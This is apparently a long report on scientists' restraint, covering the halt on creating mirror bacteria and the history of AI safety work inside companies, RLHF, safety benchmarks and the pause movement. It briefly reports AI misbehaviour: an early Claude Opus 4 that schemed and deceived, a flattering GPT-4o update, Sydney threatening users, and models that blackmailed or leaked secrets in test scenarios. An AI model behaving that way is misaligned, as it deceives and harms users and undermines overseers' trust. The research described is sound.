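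The second warning began outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019 it began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who looked into mirror life as part of that work. In February 2022 Esvelt described the danger over dinner to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping Relman would tell him he was wrong. Relman took the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, also hoping that one of them would find a flaw. None did, and each of them found part of it new.

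By late 2023 a larger group was trying to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 NSF funding. Relman and a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy visited Glass early in 2024, and Glass recalls feeling ill as the arguments against the danger failed one by one. Before publishing, members of the group briefed the White House, the United Nations and the governments of Britain and Singapore to avoid surprising anyone.

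Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. They wrote that most of them had been sceptical at first, but that they could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They wanted a rule against research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and wanted funders to say publicly that they would not pay for it, unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked for steps to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They wanted no new limits on other mirror molecules and said most work on synthetic cells could continue.

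The possibility of building in safeguards did not change their view. Engineers could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient that exists only in the laboratory, but once the bacterium existed, someone else could remove that dependence fairly easily. This objection is stronger than the one about accidents, because no laboratory can prevent this through its own precautions.

### Who has agreed to what

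The people closest to creating mirror bacteria gave up that goal. Two people who helped write the warning said in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the group behind the warning still believed this a year after issuing it. They are well placed to know about open research, but their enquiries would not reveal a secret project.

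Several funders refused to support this work, as the authors had asked. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not finance research leading to a mirror microbe, and Renaissance Philanthropy published its reasons for refusing in November 2025. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A funder's refusal binds only those who want its money, but a mirror bacterium would be extremely expensive. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that making one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. The two NSF grants came to about a thousandth of that, so a determined group would need a rich backer, and the obvious ones are now refusing.

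Appeals and official statements about the risks of mirror life followed, but none of them is binding. Nearly 100 people signed one of the appeals from the 2025 anniversary meeting at Asilomar, agreeing that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly ruled out severe risks. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety endorsed the authors' recommendations in September 2025, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on limits.

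The United States has gone furthest. On 20 July it issued a policy that bars federal agencies from paying for the creation of mirror organisms at home or abroad (United States Government, 2026). Researchers or institutions that fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to write their detailed rules. The policy exempts purely computer-based research, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a list of concern. It does not ban private work, and a ban would take a new law, but universities with federal grants must report work on creating mirror organisms even if someone else pays for it.

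This policy mostly concerns experiments that make existing germs more dangerous, and it mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote. The government would have written the policy without the 2024 warning, but it probably would not have added the footnote.

Scientists and officials also met in Paris in June 2025, in Manchester that September and in Singapore on 28 and 29 September 2026 to discuss where the limits should be. The US National Academies held a workshop in Washington in September 2025. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record that speakers disagreed about the threat and complained of a lack of evidence, and that one thought it was too early to choose ways to reduce the risk.

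Many of these activities come from one network. People who signed the *Science* article founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which has money from Coefficient Giving and the Sloan Foundation. The fund asked the National Academies to hold their workshop. The *Microbial Primer* has two authors, one of whom works for the fund. The other signed the *Science* article, as did a co-author of the strategy that RAND, an American research institute, published in July 2026. Fewer people have therefore checked the danger independently than the number of reports and meetings suggests, though this does not make the arguments wrong.

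### The case against a broad ban

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules, considers mirror organisms far beyond present-day science and opposes a broad moratorium on early research. At a Japanese meeting on synthetic cells in September 2025, a leading researcher suggested that even 100 years might not be long enough. The scientists who issued the warning also say that mirror life is probably at least a decade away. They differ from Zhu mainly in seeing that distance as a chance to act while there is little to give up, rather than as a reason to avoid acting on speculation.

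Other critics doubt the danger itself. Andrew Ellington, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly and were unlikely to survive well. Some point out that certain sugar chains already exist in both mirror-image forms, even on germs, and that the immune system recognises both. The immunologist Perrin complained to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) that the warning had said too little about the body's capacity to respond and the many drugs available. On drugs, the scientists who issued the warning mainly answer that nobody could treat all the wild animals, plants and soil.

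*Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more detailed argument from the evolutionary biologist Chikara Furusawa at a second Japanese meeting. Bacteria often make large evolutionary jumps by picking up genes from other species, but mirror bacteria could not use ordinary genes. So a mirror strain that could not make some vital compound would probably die out before it evolved the ability. This is reassuring about a deliberately weakened strain, but much less so about a mirror version of ordinary *E. coli*, which can already live without chiral nutrients.

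The evidence is incomplete on both sides. Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the 38 authors, said in a statement that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. The most direct experiment would require mirror bacteria, which the authors want nobody to make, so critics can fairly object that "compelling evidence" of safety may be impossible to produce. Indirect tests would help. Researchers could expose immune cells to mirror molecules, or grow ordinary bacteria on mirror food, which should work much like growing mirror bacteria on ordinary food. If the results supported the critics, the authors would have less reason to maintain their position.

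### Where to draw the line

Zhu is also concerned for useful research, and wants people to distinguish mirror-image molecular biology from mirror-image life. Mirror molecules last longer in the body because its enzymes cannot easily break them down. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and one of them, etelcalcetide, is made almost entirely of them.

The scientists who issued the warning reply that they already draw the line at organisms that replicate. A mirror protein cannot copy itself or evolve, so a spill would not grow. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) takes the same position, and adds that chemists could probably make enough mirror molecules for medicine without mirror bacteria. But the UK Government's record of an expert meeting in January 2025 notes that chemists cannot yet make some of the most promising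 molecules at scale, so a permanent ban on mirror organisms could keep some treatments from patients.

The line is also less clear in practice, because the authors want to stop some work well before anyone has a living cell. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome. Zhu wants to build one because it might make mirror medicines more efficiently than chemistry can. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. The PURE system, developed by Japanese researchers, is a mixture of purified cell parts, including ribosomes, that makes proteins in a test tube. If a mirror version could reproduce all its own parts, someone might enclose it in a membrane and have something close to a living cell. Ellington doubts the danger, but he told the National Academies workshop that this possibility might make a mirror ribosome a red line.

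Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that he could accept mirror ribosomes if nobody ever put them into a cell. That compromise would protect most of the medical benefit, but it would also bring mirror life one step closer, and preventing it would depend on everyone's restraint. The UK Government's record suggests limiting the length of mirror DNA that people may make. Such a limit would allow short strands for drugs but not a whole genome, and it would be easier to check than a scientist's intentions.

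### Why the warning met so little resistance

Nobody had much to lose from a ban on mirror bacteria. There was no product to withdraw, no company would lose revenue, and, unlike the supersonic airliner, the project did not support a large workforce. A few laboratories worked on mirror life with small grants, and the scientists who gave it up could keep working on synthetic cells or mirror molecules.

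It also mattered that the warning came from people who had wanted the project to succeed, because opponents could not easily dismiss Adamala or Glass as ignorant of the science or hostile to it. Participants in the Japanese meeting on synthetic cells noticed that citizens and governments were unlikely to demand that the research go ahead when scientists themselves were asking for rules. With genetic modification, researchers had lobbied governments to let the work advance despite public hostility.

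The same meeting gives reason to doubt the depth of the agreement. In the discussion and a web survey, most participants saw nothing wrong with creating controllable mirror cells, such as fragile artificial ones, provided they stayed in the laboratory. Most researchers also resisted a red line when they imagined it covering their own work. The participants may not be typical of the field, but their reaction suggests that the norm spread easily partly because so few people had to give anything up.

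That is a good argument for acting early. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass said he could imagine a future drug company promising to build completely safe mirror life and asking everyone to trust it. Such a company would have investors, staff and perhaps patients waiting for its medicines. Arthur's reasoning about early adopters, described earlier, implies that a few scientists could do in 2024 what a much larger campaign might fail to do once that company existed.

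The RAND strategy, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), gives a further reason for acting early: the first successful experiment might make containment impossible. It advises the United States to work openly with China on shared restraint and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying to. That promise makes sense only if mirror life is useless as a weapon, since it would harm whoever released it. Kalra and colleagues warn that some governments or groups might wrongly believe they could control mirror life.

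### What the norm has changed so far

No mirror bacterium would exist in 2026 even if nobody had raised the alarm. The measurable effects so far are that some scientists changed their plans and some funders closed a line of research. There is fair evidence that the group was hard to replace. The 1992 warning had changed little, and Relman's experts, who were leaders in their fields, had not worked out the argument themselves. But the danger would have become more obvious as the technology advanced, and somebody would probably have consulted an immunologist before finishing the work. The group may have brought the debate forward by several years, which matters far more if an industry would otherwise have grown up in the meantime.

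The warning may also have brought mirror life to the attention of people who would like to use it to cause harm. Church has said that a sufficiently mischievous person could start from what scientists have already published.

Related technology continues to improve, largely with the approval of the scientists who warned against mirror life. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, reported a synthetic cell nicknamed SpudCell, according to The Straits Times. They assembled it from non-living chemicals, and it copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations. It has ordinary handedness and is not fully alive, but it is progress on one of the two main obstacles to a mirror cell. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror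 cell.

The norm will probably face a serious test before anyone can build a mirror bacterium. The chief scientist of a biotechnology company said at the Japanese meeting that if someone developed a mirror-image system for making proteins without cells, it would probably be sold as long as customers wanted it, though perhaps only to approved buyers.

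## Working on AI safety from inside the field, 2000–2026

Many of the people who first feared advanced AI joined the effort to build it, whereas the biologists who warned against mirror life stopped trying to make it. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. Within a few years he decided that such a machine would probably be a catastrophe unless somebody first learned how to control it. AI at the time could not recognise a cat in a photograph, so hardly anyone else had an opinion on the question.

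These early dissenters wanted to influence what AI researchers worked on and how carefully they worked. For about twenty years, most of them thought they could do this best as colleagues. They hoped to do safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they don't, without doing much capability research, which makes the systems able to do more.

### Changing the order of inventions

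The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that nobody can reliably prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential while the world has many independent powers and little surveillance. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. People can still affect how fast each technology develops, and so which comes first. Bostrom called this differential technological development, and Drago later used the idea against the determinists. Bostrom wanted people both to slow dangerous technologies and to speed up protective ones. In biology, for example, this would mean getting vaccines and sensors before new germ weapons.

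Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in year 10 and the defence against it in year 12. If research brings the defence forward by three years and the danger by one, both arrive in year 9 and the two-year gap closes. If it brings both forward by three years, the gap is unchanged. On this reasoning, safety researchers can speed up the danger somewhat and still do good, as long as they speed up the defence more.

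Bostrom's definition included both slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, but people worried about AI mostly took up the second part. The same paper gave them some encouragement by listing superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting. Bostrom thought that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that having it early would help with other threats, such as self-copying nanomachines.

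### Why so few of them opposed AI

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) collected the reasons her colleagues in AI safety gave for not trying to slow the technology. Some thought the attempt was futile and would delay AI by a few years at most. Others expected a slowdown to restrain only the most careful companies, or only the United States, giving the lead to someone more reckless. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail because everyone likes new technology and the jobs it brings, and would make AI researchers see people working on safety as enemies and Luddites. There was also a practical argument for helping to develop AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought in 2011 that nobody could say much about making a machine safe before knowing how it would work.

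Grace, whose study of Asilomar came up earlier, doubts most of this. She writes that people often hold back valuable technologies, citing human cloning and the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed 500,000 people a year. She also saw a double standard in colleagues who would try to design a safe superintelligence but thought persuading governments was too ambitious. Many AI researchers might welcome some caution rather than be alienated by it, since the median researcher in surveys gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. And if the safety community could not risk offending anyone, other people could ask for caution instead.

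She answers the fear of losing a race with a simple game. Two rivals each decide whether to build advanced AI. A side that builds loses 1 unit, but if it builds alone, it takes 10 units from the other. If either side builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10 units. The average results for one side are as follows.

| | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
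| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You do not build | −10 | 0 |

Each side does best by copying the other, so two rivals who trust each other can both safely hold back. If the payoffs stay the same but the chance of disaster is below 45%, each should build regardless of what the other does. Above 90%, neither should build. The numbers are invented, but they show that the case for racing weakens as the danger grows. This is awkward for anyone who joined a company because they thought the danger was severe.

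### Three companies founded by people who were worried

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg considered AI the greatest risk of the century. He told TIME that he used to raise the subject with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found it "completely bonkers". Yudkowsky inspired one of the founders and helped connect the company to the investor Peter Thiel, according to *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025).

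At an event in the *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Sebastian Mallaby, the biographer of Demis Hassabis, described how Hassabis got Peter Thiel to invest in DeepMind. Hassabis went to a conference for AI enthusiasts in San Francisco, caught Thiel's interest by talking about bishops and knights in chess, and came away with $2 million for half of DeepMind. Mallaby thinks nobody else was "crazy enough" to invest. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who also worried about AI, invested later through a fund that ended up owning about 1%, according to a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014 for $658 million, after Elon Musk had also tried to buy it.

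OpenAI began as a response to that sale. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of the founders' messages, made public through court cases and by OpenAI itself. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Both men had read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, according to a reader's comment on another copy of the *OpenAI Email Archives*. In June, Altman proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also suggested delaying a letter that supported regulation until the new organisation was under way.

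On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his recruits huge counteroffers. In an email, he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that it should share less of its science as it got closer to building advanced AI, but that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI has said that it began as a nonprofit because that seemed right at the time, and later concluded that it needed a different structure to raise enough capital.

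Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued publicly, much as Altman had, that powerful AI was probably coming whatever they did, so people who took its dangers seriously should be among those building it. They also argued that they needed to have some of the most capable models in order to study them.

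Each company was founded partly in response to the one before, and the people worried about AI ended up with three leading laboratories competing with one another. The replaceability argument at the start of this report implies that this made AI harder to slow, because the departure of any one builder now matters less. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Hassabis told Mallaby, "this is war". In June 2026 he was still worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

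*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a faster race also reduces how much safety work researchers get done before AI reaches any given level. If progress doubles in speed, they can use each generation of AI systems for only half as long before the next one replaces it.

The founders of the three companies probably sped AI up, perhaps by years, although there is no good way to measure this. Google had another AI laboratory, whose researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But DeepMind might not have found another first investor in 2010, and OpenAI turned the transformer into a product with a mass audience.

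### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

People have argued in much more detail about a single technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is hard to write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better. In RLHF, a language model writes several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Engineers then train a second model, called the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the rankings. They adjust the language model over many rounds so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

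In the usual version, if two answers have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model optimized too strongly for the score will produce answers that the reward model overrates. People may also reward an answer that looks right but is wrong.

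Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2015 and developed it at OpenAI from 2017. He considered testing it with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him to use real people. In an early demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano explains that he thought of this as safety work because he wanted to study how people could supervise AI whose work they could not judge themselves, perhaps by having AI systems debate each other or help the human judges. Those schemes first needed a working version of RLHF, the simpler method. He also expected that few people would take RLHF's failures seriously until somebody had built it and seen them.

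RLHF also made language models much easier to use. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, continued whatever text it received, so it might follow a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with demonstrations and RLHF to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way, that November.

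Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on Christiano's post that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited RLHF with most of that effect. Christiano answered that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because anybody could use it easily and because the public had not noticed how good the underlying models had become. He added that somebody was bound to develop RLHF, and gave the example of John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT. Habryka objected that Schulman was also partly motivated by safety, and asked for an example of a team elsewhere that had come to RLHF independently.

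Some evidence came within weeks, when Microsoft released a chatbot in February 2023, nicknamed Sydney, that insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took it as a sign that without RLHF, companies would have had a product they could hardly sell. This inference is suggestive, but it depends on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the numbers than their tone suggested. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment in AI by 2–5%, and estimated that without its release advanced AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

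### What if the method had come a year later?

If other people had developed RLHF a year later, and ChatGPT had waited for it, AI itself would have been delayed by much less than a year. If progress is proportional to investment, losing 2–5% of investment for a year would delay progress by about one to two and a half weeks. Habryka thought that the money ChatGPT attracted sped up advanced AI three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because much of it went to companies trying to build such systems directly. His factor of five raises the upper end to 13 weeks. If RLHF gets half the credit for ChatGPT, its share of the delay is about half a week to six and a half weeks.

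In exchange, safety researchers had the method a year earlier. To make up for half a week, the field had to do about 1% more safety research in that year than it otherwise would have. To make up for six and a half weeks, it had to do 12.5% more. Only the lower figure seems easy to reach. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that most of the follow-up methods did not work well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited and worked on something else.

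Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen when AI is close to being dangerous, because researchers can then study the real problems. If so, an extra week then may be worth several earlier ones, which counts against the bargain he defends. But he also thinks that holding RLHF back would have lost most of the benefit of the delay, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up suddenly.

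Habryka was most worried about ChatGPT drawing Microsoft and Google into a race, which this estimate leaves out. ChatGPT also made voters and governments pay attention to AI earlier. The commenter who doubted the follow-up methods thought critics were wrong to focus on RLHF, and had a better complaint about safety-minded people helping to train large language models at all. The history of the three companies supports that view.

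### Do safety scores measure safety?

If capability and safety improve together, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the result as safety progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how easily this could happen. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of general ability, then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

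| Test | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would like | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Plays text adventures without seeking power or doing harm | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinions back | −66.8% |

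For comparison, students' mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of 81.5%. The tests in the top three rows therefore mostly measured capability. RLHF aims at the kind of improvement that MT-Bench rewards, so a better MT-Bench score was poor evidence of safety. More capable models were also more sycophantic. RLHF may encourage this, because people like to be agreed with, but it can't be the whole explanation, since models that had not yet been tuned for chat showed nearly the same pattern.

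Later studies tested what models do, and mostly found that capability was a weak predictor of safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models turn to dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and general ability, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, put models in fictional situations where they could blackmail somebody or leak secrets. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to do this more often, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. Extending the comparison to 40 models weakened the correlation to −0.16, so the original pattern may have been partly chance.

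Newer models do not seem to have changed this. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) rates models' responses for capability and for how well they avoid physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on safety. Google's Gemini models gained about 0.6 on capability and no more than 0.11 on safety.

These results are good news for people who work on safety, in the sense that their work is not redundant. Wang and colleagues also found that models of similar capability differed in safety depending on which company made them. That fits the idea that choices inside companies matter, but the study doesn't show which choices matter, because it covered only a dozen companies and few models from each.

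A funder could use such measurements to put Bostrom's idea into practice. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that pays only for safety projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a fixed limit. The fund would probably have refused RLHF. But Ren and colleagues measured finished tests across dozens of models, and found that researchers are bad at guessing beforehand which tests will be independent of capability. A funder would have to make that guess about research nobody has done yet. The gap between capability and safety may also widen as companies use AI for more of their research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that safety may be harder to speed up this way than capability, because it is harder to measure.

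### What the insiders changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks between September 2023 and May 2024. These documents list dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each company promises for models that have them. Britain and the United States set up government institutes that test new models, often before release. The institutes depend on the companies' cooperation, and neither can forbid a release.

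These measures have changed several releases. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections under its framework, because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make such a weapon. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had advised against releasing an early version because it schemed and deceived too often, and Anthropic trained the model further before launch. That July the American institute found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computers it was using, and OpenAI fixed them within a working day. In April 2026 Anthropic applied differential technological development by giving Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first.

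In other cases companies went ahead despite warnings or weakened their promises. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 although some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The updated model was excessively flattering, partly because OpenAI had given more weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and the company withdrew the update within days. The same month OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate.

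Nearly all of these decisions affected how or when a company released a model. There is much less evidence that insiders changed a company's training plans. The main example is Anthropic's delay of its next training run by at least six weeks, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Some of the safeguards would exist even if nobody feared catastrophe, because companies have commercial reasons not to sell a product that helps criminals or embarrasses the company.

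An earlier episode shows how little one careful company can achieve by waiting. Anthropic had a version of its Claude chatbot ready in 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid speeding up a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March. Its decision to wait had delayed the race by a few months at most, and it had given up a chance to be first.

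### The people who left

The strongest test of influence from inside came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The founders had put the board in charge so that profit would not decide everything. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them apparently for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board could legally replace the company's leaders, but the staff and investors could make the company worthless if it did.

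Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, left in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's old team and later led OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, left the same month. OpenAI had promised that research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team.

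Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human level. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their shares. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the condition and let former employees keep their shares. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies called for a right to warn the public about risks. By leaving, he changed a company rule within weeks, which is more than many people achieve by staying, but he did not change what OpenAI built.

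People who left AI companies have disagreed about where to go next. Leike joined Anthropic, continuing to work on safety from inside the industry after giving up on one company. Kokotajlo started a forecasting group outside the industry. Many who left earlier had preferred Anthropic, but in February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team there, resigned, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Others have kept their jobs and signed a public statement asking for AI to advance more slowly.

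If the most worried tenth of a company's safety staff resign in protest, the company can replace them, probably with people who worry less. Threatening to resign gives employees more influence than resigning, especially when many make the threat together, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated as CEO.

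## Asking for AI to be slowed: from a fringe request to company statements, 2022–2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of competing AI companies jointly asked the American government to help prepare ways of slowing AI down. They did not threaten to resign. Less than four years earlier, most people working on AI safety had considered slowing AI down hopeless or harmful.

By then, investors and governments backed AI heavily, but most Americans told pollsters that they wanted it to advance more slowly. The people asking for a slowdown dissented from decision-makers, and public agreement had so far given them little influence.

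### The essay of December 2022

Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022 as a reply to her colleagues in AI safety. As described earlier, they feared that trying to slow AI would be futile, mean losing a race or alienate AI researchers. Some also told her that regulators understood too little to write good rules. Others thought that safety research works best on systems that are nearly dangerous, so any slowdown should wait until such systems exist. Grace suspected that some also had less respectable reasons, such as hoping AI would extend their own lives, not wanting to sound like Luddites, or picturing sabotage whenever anyone mentioned slowing AI.

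Grace answered that most ways of slowing a technology are dull. Funders can pay for other work, companies can publish less or agree on conditions for halting a project, and governments can limit the supply of chips. Regulators can slow an industry without understanding it well, because obstructing it is easier than making it work. Restraint doesn't always need a treaty. People avoid eating sand without one because they don't want to eat it, and she thought AI developers might likewise hold back if they understood the danger to themselves.

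The comparison with sand works only for people who think disaster is almost certain. A company that expects a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 95% chance of great wealth would be tempted to go ahead. Grace also guessed that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would bring a decent slowdown, though she admitted she had little evidence for this.

A reader who reviewed the essay about a year later guessed that it was very influential, because many people in AI safety had started trying to slow AI around the time it appeared. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay, so it is unclear from the timing which of the two changed their minds. The reviewer also complained that the arguments that later won the most support were about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, and would count against many technologies that pose no comparable danger.

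### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies, published the first prominent request on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. No leading laboratory paused. Musk started an AI company that year. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so a pause might have held back its competitors more than OpenAI.

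In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, written by the Center for AI Safety, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Acknowledging the danger had become respectable for a company leader, but none of the three asked for a slowdown.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. This time the ban would end when certain conditions were met instead of after a set number of months, and it would not apply to existing AI. The signatories included the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist.

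| Date | Request | When it would end | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | More than 30,000 people |
| May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | No slowdown requested | Hundreds of researchers and executives |
| October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Once there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | More than 100,000 people |
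| July 2026 | Develop the tools to slow AI later | No slowdown requested yet | More than 1,200 AI company employees |

### PauseAI and its neighbours

Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI in the Netherlands in May 2023. About two years later, by its own count, it had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, and by autumn 2026 it was active in 17. It wants a treaty that stops companies from training the most capable AI systems until people know how to keep them under control. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal by da Rui and Fournes, puts the group's total budget since 2023 at $600,000.

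PauseAI's protests have been small but have grown quickly. In London, a few dozen people came in the summer of 2025 and about 300 in February 2026, when it marched with a new group called Pull the Plug (Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*). Roughly 1,000 came on 21 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), although Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported only hundreds. If the higher figure is right, attendance doubled about every five months between February and November.

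A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* had projected slower growth, to about 10,000 marchers by early 2029. The organisers had imagined a march of a million people that would force the prime minister to start negotiating a global pause. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten doublings, or more than four years even at the faster rate, and few movements keep doubling for that long.

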